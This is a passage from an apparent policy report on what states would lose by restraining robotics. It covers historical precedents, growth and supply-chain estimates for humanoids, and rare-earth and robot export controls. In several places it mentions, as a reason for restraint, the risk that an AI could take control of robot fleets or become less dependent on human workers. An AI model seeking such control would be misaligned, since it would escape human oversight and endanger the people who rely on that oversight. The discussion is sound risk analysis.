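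### The American supersonic airliner

In March 1971 Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner that Boeing was developing mostly with government money. Opponents thought it a waste of public money and objected to the sonic booms, the noise around airports and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Airlines had already provisionally ordered 122.

This case is the closest of the six to a commercial race, because America's rivals carried on. Britain and France put Concorde into service in 1976. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Supporters of the American supersonic airliner had warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation, but only 14 Concordes ever flew for airlines, while Boeing sold well over a thousand of its slower 747s. The British and French governments never recovered what they had spent on Concorde.

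Congress was right about the market, even though the cancellation cost thousands of jobs around Seattle at a bad time for Boeing. It also left European engineers with experience of working together, which arguably helped Airbus, later Boeing's main competitor.

In 1973 American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land by any country's aircraft, which closed many of the routes that Concorde, a foreign rival, might have flown. A state with a large market can therefore lose less by giving up a technology if it also refuses to buy that technology from others. China's market for robots is large enough to have a similar effect, but China is also the main maker of robots, so any restrictions would mainly affect its own manufacturers.

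### The pledge not to blow up satellites

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive "direct-ascent" anti-satellite tests, in which a missile fired from the ground, a ship or an aircraft smashes into a satellite. The debris can hit any country's spacecraft. Russia's test in November 2021 created more than 1,800 pieces large enough to track, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. China's test in 2007 created more than 3,500, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later.

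The foundation, which advocates the peaceful use of space, thinks these missiles have limited military value. Everyone can see who fired one, the debris also threatens the attacker's satellites, and destroying one satellite does little harm to a network of hundreds. An army can jam or hack a satellite instead.

The United States gave up very little when it pledged not to destroy satellites in missile tests. It had not destroyed one that way since 2008, according to Astronomy's *U.S. pledges not to destroy its own satellites with missile tests*, and the pledge doesn't cover one satellite attacking another. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the wording lets the United States keep developing the missiles, and the Secure World Foundation adds that it could use them in a war. The United States also has missile-defence interceptors, which need the same rocket motors and guidance as anti-satellite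 missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026), an interceptor with a range of 2,000 kilometres could typically reach a satellite about 1,000 kilometres up. A satellite is often easier to hit than a missile because its path is predictable and it carries no decoys.

By November 2022, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea had joined the United States in pledging not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the pledge. By January 2025, 37 countries besides the United States had made it, including France, Australia and Italy. But only four states have ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, so most of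 the signatories promised not to do something they had never done. Three of those four, Russia, China and India, appear not to have joined.

No state appears to have carried out such a test since Russia's in 2021, which is encouraging, but the competition has moved to other weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Air Force secretary confirmed that his country has weapons in orbit, though he did not describe them. Reuters then reported in *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026) that China had tested part of a system for striking satellites with a missile or other projectile. Two of the sources said the test left no dangerous debris. The American pledge was meant to encourage this, but China might have avoided debris anyway to protect its own satellites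 and astronauts.

The pledge is also easy to abandon. Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* points out that the United States has never written it into law.

### When was restraint cheap?

Five conditions limited what states lost by giving up a technology, though no case fully met all five. The ratings are rough. "Substitute" means the state had another way to do the same job, and "norm" means other states accepted a similar limit.

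| What the state gave up | Low military value | Substitute | No near rival | Easy to reverse | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: better guns | Yes, in peacetime | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| China: ocean expeditions | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| US: biological weapons | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| South Africa: nuclear weapons | Yes, by 1989 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
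| US: supersonic airliner | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| US: destructive satellite tests | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |

Every case at least partly met two of the conditions: the technology had low military value, and the state had a substitute for it. Where the state had a near rival, the substitute was a good one. The United States could give up biological weapons even if the Soviet Union had them because it had nuclear weapons, and it could give up supersonic airliners even if Europe had Concorde because it had the 747. A norm against the technology helped but wasn't essential, and South Africa was the only case where the norm came early enough to influence the original decision.

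These cases are famous and not a random sample, so the pattern may partly reflect which stories people tell. People who argue for restraint would rarely mention a state that gave up a vital technology and lost a war soon afterwards.

Few of the technologies in these precedents were both profitable and decisive in war, which is still an important reply to Grace. Vaccines, cloning and fracking can be profitable, but armies don't need them to win battles. Nuclear weapons can be decisive but aren't profitable, and most of the states that built them have kept them. Nuclear power comes closer to being both, and several countries kept building reactors while others stopped. Human genetic modification might one day give a country both advantages, but they would take a generation to appear, and nobody has shown that it would work.

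Industrial robots are already profitable, and they could be decisive in a long war because they increase a state's capacity to make weapons. Most of the technologies that states gave up on their own did not have both of these traits.

Grace has another argument that doesn't depend on history. In a simple model, two states each decide whether to build a dangerous technology. Building costs one unit. If only one state builds, it takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a chance of a disaster in which both lose ten. When that chance is 50%, the average results for one of the states are:

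| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | −6 | −1 |
| It holds back | −10 | 0 |

Under the assumed payoffs, each state does best by copying the other when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Mutual restraint can then last without a treaty if both sides understand the danger and expect the other to hold back. Below 45%, a state should build regardless of what its rival does, and above 90% it should never build.

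Grace says the numbers are invented, and the 45% depends heavily on them. If a disaster did 1,000 units of harm instead of ten, a state whose rival was holding back should hold back too once the chance of disaster reached about 1%. The 90% would not change, because a rival that builds has already created the danger. In this model, fear of disaster is therefore a good reason for states to hold back together, but rarely for one to hold back alone.

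The model fits robots imperfectly. A single new factory adds very little danger, and the danger also depends on what happens with AI. A government could easily decide each year that another year of production was safe enough, even if ten such years were not. But a large state that held back alone would reduce the number of robots an AI could take over, which the model doesn't allow for.

### How would limits on robots compare?

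The four forms of robot restraint meet the five conditions to different degrees. The table assumes that the United States or China acts alone.

| Form of restraint | Low military value | Substitute | No near rival | Easy to reverse | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General slowdown | No | Poor | No | No | Unlikely |
| Cap on robot numbers | Depends on the cap | Partly | Only for China, and only in humanoids | Partly | Difficult |
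| Ban on certain capabilities | Yes now, probably not later | Yes, human workers | Only for China, and only in humanoids | Partly | Possible |
| Ban on factories without people | Yes now, probably not later | Yes, human workers | No | Yes | Possible |

A general slowdown in robotics would be the worst option because it would hold back the car and electronics plants that a government would convert to military production in a long war. It would also be hard to undo, since suppliers would close and engineers would find other work, much as China lost its great shipyards.

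A cap on humanoids alone would do much less economic harm today, since few of them do regular work and people or ordinary robot arms can usually take their place. China makes nearly all of them, so it could pause with less fear that a rival would catch up, as the Ming court could when it stopped its expeditions. But China would lose the most sales, and it hopes humanoids will replace some of its shrinking workforce. An American cap would do little economic harm at first, but it would also restrain very few machines. Other countries would probably argue over their shares, as naval powers did when they negotiated limits on warships.

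A ban on capabilities has a better chance of becoming a norm because it applies equally to everyone. The losses from banning human-level hands would grow as robot hands improved, and they would grow fastest in jobs such as repairing power lines, where the ban would do most to keep people necessary. If war came, a state that had stopped work on robotic hands would need years to catch up with one that hadn't.

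Requiring people in factories looks like the least burdensome rule because nearly every factory already has them. Like the satellite pledge, it forbids something almost nobody is doing yet. Workers who fear for their jobs might support it in many countries, and a state could reverse it quickly by sending the workers home once machines could do their jobs. But once companies wanted to remove their last workers, the rule would start to cost money and reduce military output.

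None of the six cases involved a general-purpose technology, one that improves work across much of the economy, as electricity and computers did. Ocean-going ships come nearest, since they served trade, war and exploration. China could give them up with little harm only while nobody else used them to reach Asia in force. Robots are already in factories on every industrial continent, and a state that stopped buying them would have noticeably higher costs within a few years.

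Japan's gun laws and the satellite pledge may be more useful models, because both restricted how people used a technology without taking it away. Japanese farmers kept guns for shooting boar, and American forces kept interceptors for shooting down missiles. A similar rule for robots would let factories buy as many as they liked but reserve some essential jobs for people, such as final repairs in chip plants and on the power grid. This would cost far less than a general slowdown. But the country would still have many capable robots, which its government, or an AI that had taken control of them, could put into those jobs as soon as the rule no longer held.

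## What would a state lose by slowing robotics alone?

If a state slows robotics alone, how far it falls behind depends mainly on how fast its rivals are growing. Suppose two states make equal numbers of robots, and output in each doubles every d months. One freezes its output for T months, then resumes growth at the old rate. From then on, its rival makes 2^(T/d) times as many robots. If output doubles every year, a two-year freeze leaves the state that paused with a quarter of its rival's output.

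A state that slows down falls less far behind than one that stops. Suppose two states start with equal output, and both double it every d months. If one state's doubling time rises to D months for a period of T months, its rival ends up with 2^(T/d − T/D) times its output. For example, a state that took two years to double its output while its rival doubled every year would end up with half its rival's output, compared with a quarter if it had stopped growing.

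### Two years at recent growth rates

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each kind companies made worldwide in 2025 and how fast output grew between 2022 and 2025. The last column gives the formula's result for a two-year freeze.

| Type of robot | World output in 2025 | Doubling time | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 16-fold |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 5.3-fold |
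| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.7-fold |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 1.5-fold |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.2-fold |

The number of machines involved suggests that a state would lose less by slowing humanoids than by slowing arms, even though humanoid production is growing faster. At the same growth rates, companies would have made about 1,000 humanoids and 480,000 arms two years earlier. Going back to those levels would mean making 15,000 fewer humanoids and 90,000 fewer arms a year. The arms weld cars and assemble electronics, while most of the humanoids go to research or marketing.

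The trend also starts from a tiny base, and such fast growth is much harder to sustain once output is large. Even if growth sped up, the formula would greatly overstate the useful work lost in a freeze. China expects to make 100,000 humanoids in 2026, about six times the estimated world output for 2025. At that rate, a two-year freeze would open a gap in output of nearly 40-fold, but officials aim to put only about a tenth as many humanoids to work as China expects to make.

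The figure for four-legged robots deserves more weight because customers buy them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers charge over 90% less for them than the American company Boston Dynamics. A state that froze production would lose machines that already do a job, though only in a narrow range of work.

### How fast could robots build robots?

All these growth rates come from a world in which people build the robots. They could be far too low in an industrial explosion, where robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides this process into three stages. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, and call the paper a rough research note.

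In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, and AI tells them how to do their jobs better and reorganises whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output would rise about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms, and a twofold gain from office workers who move into manual jobs once AI does their old ones. The first two numbers come from the current gap between average and top performers, and it is optimistic to assume that nearly everyone could reach the top. But this stage would not need any new robots, so a state that restricted robots could still have AI direct its workers. Even a small part of the tenfold gain would outweigh a two-year delay in robotic arms.

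In the second stage, robots replace the workers, until factories can make everything needed for more factories. In the third, extremely small machines do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster. Davidson and Hadshar think output might eventually double in days or weeks. Part of their evidence is that fruit fly populations can double in days. The third stage is too speculative to guide a decision about humanoids today.

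The start of the second stage matters most to what a state would lose by delaying, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate its speed in two ways. American factories produce value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If they produced only more factories, they could double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to one year or less. The second estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that did the work of six ordinary labourers, because it never slept and worked faster, would earn about $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would repay that in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one to two years because new factories are expensive, especially when built in a hurry, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers.

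Both methods assume that AI can control a robot as well as a person controls their own body, that this control is cheap, and that materials don't run short. Even under these assumptions, the doubling time is uncertain. Davidson and Hadshar's main text gives about a year, while their appendix ends with "a few years". A state that delayed for two years would fall behind by a factor of four if output doubled every year, but by a factor of only 1.6 if it doubled every three years.

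In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates a similar speed from more detailed data. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and what equipment and buildings each held. From these he calculates how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested everything it could. Output would double about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If the economy consumed half its output, output would double every 20 months.

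Over five years, an economy that doubled every 20 months would grow eightfold, while one that doubled every year would grow 32-fold. A country could therefore fall behind by a factor of four just by letting its people enjoy more of what the robots made. Binder discusses why competition makes it hard for a country to choose slower growth in Forethought's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*

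### Would the gap keep widening?

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as companies learn to make robots more cheaply. They estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. A short delay could then leave a state permanently behind. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. If a state started two years late, its rival would have 4 times as many robots after the rival's first three years, 11 times as many after four and a half years, and 45 times as many after five and a quarter.

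This calculation assumes that the late state learns only from its own factories. In practice it could also copy its rival by buying the rival's robots and taking them apart, hiring its engineers or stealing its designs. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats copying as the most serious objection to the idea that a leading country could come to produce nearly all the world's output. It tentatively concludes that a country could do this, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

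Trade also protects a country that falls behind. When two countries trade freely, each benefits from the other's growth, so a leader would probably need more than half of the world's output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. A country that limited its own robots could still import cheap goods made by robots elsewhere. It could not count on buying weapons from a rival, so copying and trade protect its standard of living better than its security.

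### What factory-building times imply

For factories to double in number every year, companies have to finish new ones within a year. They can do that in China. Denain and Rivière note that Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, construction takes two years or more, so factories there couldn't double in number every year at first unless companies converted existing car plants.

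Building factories more slowly than China could set a Western country back as much as deliberate restraint would. Suppose demand for humanoids jumps everywhere on the same day, and output then doubles every nine months wherever there are factories. If China's first new plants open 15 to 18 months before America's, China will be making three to four times as many humanoids for this reason alone. Converting car plants would remove most of the gap, so keeping plants it could convert may matter as much to the United States as how many humanoids it makes now.

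Denain and Rivière have also estimated how many humanoid robots the world could be making each year by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027. They assume companies would by then be making about 200,000 a year, and that human engineers and workers would still run the factories. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year seems clearly achievable. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if suppliers expand quickly, especially makers of precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into strength at a robot's joints. More than 15 million would require unusual luck.

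These projections show the effect of a delay better than the present trend does. For output to grow from 200,000 to between 1.5 and 3 million in three years, it has to double every 9 to 12 months, so a two-year delay would reduce output by a factor of four to six. In the more ambitious range, the factor would be 9 to 14. The gap could therefore come close to the 16-fold one in the table, but it would involve millions of useful machines instead of a few thousand research robots.

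Binder expects more robots than this, with annual output rising from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. He assumes that AI can do any human job and that investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Denain and Rivière don't account for robots building other robots, so their figures could be too low if his assumptions hold, but the extra output from this would come too late to remove the initial delays.

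### Do authoritarian states have an advantage?

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. With that advantage, a state could lose the race to AGI and still become the dominant industrial power. Slowing robotics would then be riskier for the United States than a lead in AI suggests.

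This idea has some historical support. *Regimes and Industrialization* (Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen, 2020) tests it on 200 years of data from most of the world's countries, using railway freight, energy consumption, iron and steel production, and manufacturing output. It concludes that industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may do better than democracies, and suggests three reasons. Industrial subsidies reward the small elites that keep autocrats in power. Autocrats have more to fear from losing a war, so they want the industry that supplies an army. Autocrats can also take land and crush protests, which makes factories quicker and cheaper to build.

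Most of those countries were moving farmers into steel mills and textile plants using methods that others had already worked out, whereas nobody has yet run an economy on robots. An autocracy can also waste effort on a large scale, as China's government did during the Great Leap Forward when it took pots and pans from its citizens to make steel in backyard furnaces. And the power to force through factories would make it easier for Beijing to ban or slow robots if it ever wanted to.

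### Why a leader can afford more restraint than a follower

China installs so many more robots than the United States that the two countries face almost opposite choices. In 2025, Chinese factories installed about nine times as many industrial robots as American factories did. The increase in China's installations from 2024 to 2025 was 50% larger than total American installations in 2025.

If the United States had installed no robots in 2025, the world total would have been 6% lower, at about 565,000, which is still more than in 2024. Installations did fall that year by 11% in the European Union, as Popa reports, and by 19% in Japan, yet the world total rose by 11%. A state that trails the leader and slows down alone therefore gives up robots of its own without noticeably slowing their spread worldwide.

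The loss would also come quickly. American factories had 393,700 robots in use at the end of 2024, according to IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). They installed 34,200 that year, but the number in use grew by only 3%, so about two-thirds of the new robots must have replaced old ones. If American factories stopped buying robots, the number in use would shrink by roughly 6% a year.

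China has much more room to slow down. If it froze annual robot installations at the 2025 level and American installations kept growing by 12% a year, as they did in 2025, the United States would need about 20 years to match it. China's lead in humanoids is proportionally larger but could disappear sooner. In the first half of 2026, it shipped about 33 times as many as everyone else combined, so their output would have to double about five times to catch up. If China froze its output, that would take two and a half years with a doubling every six months, or nearly four years with one every nine months.

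China would lose the least ground by holding back. Its restraint would also do the most for safety, because a Chinese freeze would have a large effect on the world total. But China's leaders may see factories as their answer to an American lead in AI, and a pause in robotics as giving up their stronger position.

American restraint has another weakness if American companies keep selling AI abroad. Forethought expects American AI systems to direct workers and machines in countries such as Germany, because most of the world's factories are outside the United States. A limit on robots at home would then move robot production to other countries, where American AI would direct it.

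### What each form of restraint would cost

A state would lose the most from a general slowdown. Although the two-year gap in robotic arms would be only 1.2-fold, the slowdown would affect every factory that uses them, including factories that could make weapons. If robots began to build robots, the slowdown would also delay the whole growth process, and the gap could reach fourfold or more.

A state loses nothing by capping robot numbers until companies want to exceed the cap. The *AI 2040* scenario's limit of fourfold growth a year allows a doubling every six months. Humanoid output grew at that rate between 2022 and 2025, so the limit would not have slowed it. Under a stricter cap of twofold growth a year, a state would fall behind by a factor of four after two years if its rivals kept quadrupling their output annually.

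A state would lose little for now by banning human-level robot hands. Denain and Rivière think the work most likely to create demand for robots soon, in warehouses, logistics and light manufacturing, doesn't require full dexterity. But good software can make up for crude hands, which weakens the ban as a safeguard. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If AI can do the same, robots might still be able to replace the people who maintain a state's power stations, even with the ban in place.

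A rule that kept people in factories might barely reduce output for years. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. He uses this to explain why a few tasks that are hard to automate wouldn't stop an industrial explosion, but the same reasoning applies if a government reserves one essential task in 20 for people. If output doubled every year, it would take more than four years for the rule to limit production. The rule would reduce output sooner if the reserved tasks required rare skills, or if machines sat idle overnight until someone arrived.

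A state would probably lose least from rules on who controls a robot, since it could still have as many robots as it liked. RAND's rules on software would still add some work and delay, and human approvals could become a serious bottleneck if robots needed new instructions every day. A state could reduce the delay by approving whole classes of routine changes in advance, though this would weaken the protection.

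### The case that lone restraint would be ruinous

Binder argues most forcefully against slowing robotics alone. If AI can do every job that people do remotely, it can also operate machinery. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, so investors would put a lot of money into robots. A country would no longer need a large population to have a large industry or army. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival, and therefore far more of every kind of weapon.

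Restraint would be hard to maintain even within one country. If one American state banned the robots, Binder expects the factories to move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave up the robots and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. If the United States started later, it might never get the chance to catch up, because China could use its greater military power to prevent it.

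The argument is strong if AGI arrives and can run robots cheaply. Grilo (2026) replies in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder himself thinks current AI systems are not close to AGI. Today's prices are also far too high for a six-week payback, since each of State Grid's planned humanoids would cost as much as employing an inspector for nearly 17 years.

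An industrial explosion would also begin slowly, even in Binder's model. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. During the first doubling, a two-year delay would leave a state behind by a factor of only 1.4. A government that had held back would therefore have some time to notice and change course, provided it could still build quickly.

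### The case that restraint is affordable for now

While robots remain of limited use, a state can hold back the most general-purpose ones and lose very little it needs, because people and ordinary robot arms can do the same work. If robots improved, the state could copy its rivals' designs and convert car plants to build them in less than a year.

A state that had slowed robotics wouldn't need an enormous workforce to catch up. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories. Building the factories would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000. Most of these jobs don't require advanced skills, so companies could train workers while the factories were being built.

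A state would also lose experience, though this loss is less visible. Robots at work produce data that developers use to train better ones, and suppliers learn to make parts by filling orders. A state that bought no humanoids for five years might be able to build the bodies but not make them useful. It could limit this loss by allowing research and small trials, because the risk comes from large fleets, which could make AI less dependent on people.

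A state would lose the least by slowing robotics now, partly because slowing it now does the least good. Humanoids can't yet repair power lines, so they don't reduce AI's reliance on the people who can. An early limit is worth having mainly because new software could quickly give robots such skills, and because governments will find it harder to agree on a limit once the robots are making money.

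The clearest sign that a state would soon lose more by slowing robotics alone would be repeat orders for general-purpose robots from private factories that paid full price. A first order may be only an experiment, but a company that tries 50 humanoids on ordinary work and then buys 500 more with its own money has found that they are worth the price. Purchases by a state monopoly such as State Grid would be weaker evidence.

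Once such orders became common, a state's output would halve relative to its rivals' with each doubling period it waited. China could wait for the orders and still open new factories within a year. A Western country that needed two years to build a plant would have to start before the evidence was clear, or keep enough car plants and suppliers ready to switch to making robots.

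## Could control over robot parts be used to hold every country back?

A state that slows its own robotics industry leaves its rivals free to carry on, unless they need a part it can withhold. The closest model is compute governance, which controls AI by tracking and limiting the advanced chips and data centres it needs. Robots have two obvious chokepoints. China makes nearly all the permanent magnets in their motors, and American companies design the best computers for running their AI. How much control these parts give depends on how soon a rival could replace them and whether the countries that supply them would also limit their own robots.

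### What goes into a humanoid

Each joint of a humanoid has an actuator, which turns electricity into movement. It usually contains a motor, a reducer, a sensor that measures the joint's position, and a board that drives the motor. Actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Sensors make up another 10 to 20%, computers and controllers 10 to 15%, and the battery 5 to 10%. The parts for one robot now cost between $30,000 and $150,000.

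Humanoids use three kinds of precision reducer. Planetary gearboxes carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs, cycloidal or "RV" reducers are common in elbows, and compact strain wave gears, or harmonic drives, fit into wrists and fingers. According to Humanoid Guide (2026), which sells market reports, Nabtesco has 65% of the RV market and Harmonic Drive Systems has 50% of the harmonic drive market. Both companies are Japanese, but Chinese makers already have 42% of the harmonic drive market and a cost advantage of 30 to 70%. Planetary gearboxes come from a wider range of companies, mainly Japanese and German, according to TrendForce's *Promising Future for Humanoid Robots Spurs Growth in Reducer Industry*.

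Some humanoids also have planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push in a straight line. McKinsey considers them an even tighter bottleneck than harmonic drives, because few companies make them, delivery is slow and there are few substitutes. The Swedish company SKF makes them. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Market Growth 2026-2032* estimates that companies made about 15,700 of these screws for humanoids in 2025. That is roughly one per humanoid made that year. A robot with screws in both legs needs at least two, so many designs must do without them.

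Motors are plentiful because cars and household electronics use similar ones, but their magnets are not. China has 90% of the world's capacity to make permanent magnets, while Japan and the United States have 3% each, according to McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge*. But China has only 40% of the capacity for precision bearings and position sensors, and 30% for driver boards.

Force sensors, which measure how hard a robot is pushing, come from a few specialists such as ATI Industrial Automation and OnRobot. These companies have to calibrate their sensors carefully and have automated little of the work. Batteries are easier to get, since Chinese, South Korean and Japanese companies make them in huge quantities.

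Most humanoid makers buy a ready-made module for the onboard computer, most often from Nvidia's Jetson series. Qualcomm, another American chip designer, has launched a processor for humanoids, and Tesla has adapted the computer from its cars.

### How many humanoids could today's parts support?

Denain and Rivière divide the world's annual output of each part by the number that one humanoid needs. Companies make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 robots. The 2 million cycloidal reducers, at four per robot, are also enough for 500,000, and the 12 million strain wave gears, at 12 per robot, are enough for a million. Since each robot needs all three parts, this output could supply at most 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025.

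The last column of the table is a rough judgement of how soon a country could manage without its present suppliers.

| Part | Main makers | Humanoids a year that present output could support | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Several, mainly Japanese and German | 500,000 | One to three years |
| Cycloidal reducers | Nabtesco | 500,000 | One to three years |
| Harmonic drives | Harmonic Drive Systems, Chinese firms | 1 million | Short, if either Japan or China will sell |
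| Force and torque sensors | A few specialists | 1.25 million | A few years |
| Planetary roller screws | SKF and a few others | 1.5 million | A few years |
| Servo motors | Many | 4.5 million | Short, apart from the magnets |
| Rare-earth magnets | Chinese firms | No estimate | Several years |
| Batteries | Chinese, South Korean and Japanese firms | Far more than any plausible demand | Short |
| AI computer | Nvidia, Qualcomm, Tesla | No estimate | Short for a weaker one, years for an equal one |

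China expects to make about 100,000 humanoids in 2026. If each had the full set of reducers, they would use a fifth of the supply, though small robots such as Noetix's Bumi presumably need fewer or cheaper ones.

The practical limit is below 500,000, because the calculation assumes every reducer in the world goes into humanoids, and makers of factory arms need them too. It also assumes robots with simple hands and only 22 reducers each. By McKinsey's count, Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands. Denain and Rivière expect the number of reducers per robot to at least triple if other makers copy Tesla. A shortage would therefore push companies toward robots with simpler hands.

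Denain and Rivière expect the limit to rise. Reducers have to be accurate to micrometres, while chips require nanometres, and reducer makers don't need a clean room. Chinese companies are also entering the market, investing heavily and accepting lower profits than their Japanese rivals. Denain and Rivière consider it reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and at least quadruple by 2030. If demand suddenly jumped, output could grow 10-fold to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

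McKinsey is less confident about harmonic drives, which require special tools and measuring equipment to make and long testing before a customer accepts them. But robot makers can change their designs. Patsnap, which sells patent data, found that the American humanoid maker Figure AI had filed seven patents on cycloidal reducers and interpreted them as insurance against a shortage of harmonic drives. A shortage of reducers could hold back a sudden boom for a year or two, but Japan could not use reducers to hold China back for long.

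### The rare-earth controls of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, as its tariff dispute with the United States escalated, China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets made with them. Neodymium, the main rare earth in the strongest magnets, was never on the list, as the analyst Henry Sanderson told S&P Global (2026). But makers add a little dysprosium or terbium, both of which were on the list, to keep magnets from weakening when they get too hot. This matters for robots because some of their joint motors run very hot. CursDeGuvernare's *Războiul roboților humanoizi* (2026), which relays an article promoting an American rare-earth company, estimates that a humanoid has about 30 motors and 4.5 kilograms of magnets.

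Within weeks, Elon Musk said the controls had affected production of Optimus. China wanted an assurance that the magnets would not be used for military purposes, and a licence could take from weeks to months, according to Ferra.ru's *Производство роботов Tesla Optimus замедлилось из-за ограничений Китая* (2025), which relays a Reuters report. Musk's statement shows that China can delay a foreign robot maker, but it does not show how many robots Tesla lost.

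On 9 October 2025 China expanded its export controls to cover more rare earths, some lithium batteries and the technology for processing rare earths. For the first time it also claimed control over certain goods made abroad, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). The threshold was Chinese rare earths worth 0.1% of a product's value, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) explains. A Korean company selling a $500 motor to an American robot maker might have needed Beijing's permission because the motor contained 50 cents' worth of Chinese rare earths.

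Most of these rules never took effect, because China suspended them until 10 November 2026 after Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies affiliated with those on its blacklist, for about the same period, according to Pillsbury (2025). Project Blue, a research firm that follows these minerals, reports that before the suspension, magnet exporters held back shipments because they were unsure which licences the October rules required, and even some companies with valid permits waited.

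The licences of April 2025 stayed in force throughout the pause. Mining Technology (2026) reports that six months into the pause, the broker EBC Financial Group found little progress in reducing the world's dependence on China.

On 9 November 2026, one day before its pause on new rare earth controls was due to end, China extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later it extended its suspension of a separate ban, on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had not given up its system of controls. China still requires licences and bans sales to the American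 military.

Short extensions let Beijing maintain the threat while it negotiates over trade, but they are less useful to a company deciding whether to build a robot factory that will need magnets for ten years.

### China's controls on robots themselves

On 30 November 2026 China announced export controls on robots, to start on 29 December. A four-legged robot will need a licence if it meets any of several conditions, such as weighing at least 80 kilograms with its battery, running at 20 kilometres an hour or jumping 60 centimetres. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) sets out the conditions and reports that the commerce ministry imposed the controls because such robots can do military work such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

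The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes China's export controls as a curb on humanoids, but most finished humanoids are exempt. AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* says they are exempt because they have limited military value.

The controls also cover a joint if its maker designed it for a controlled robot and it exceeds both 200 newton-metres of torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram. A joint that produces 250 newton-metres would need a licence if it weighed two kilograms, but not if it weighed three.

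The rules on software and know-how are broader, covering every kind of legged robot, including humanoids. Companies will need permission to export simulators, systems for training AI models, and technology for dexterous hands and motion control, although motion control for basic research is exempt. So foreign customers can still buy most Chinese humanoids, but they may find it harder to learn how to make them.

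Citi analysts saw no immediate effect on China's humanoid supply chain from the country's new export controls, according to CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge*. Unitree's shares fell 8%, and *Legged Robot Exports Restricted by China in New Controls* (Mills, 2026) gives one likely reason, that the company earned about 44% of its 2025 revenue abroad. The controls don't restrict what Chinese companies build or use at home, so they don't slow robotics in the country that makes almost all humanoids.

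### American computers for robots

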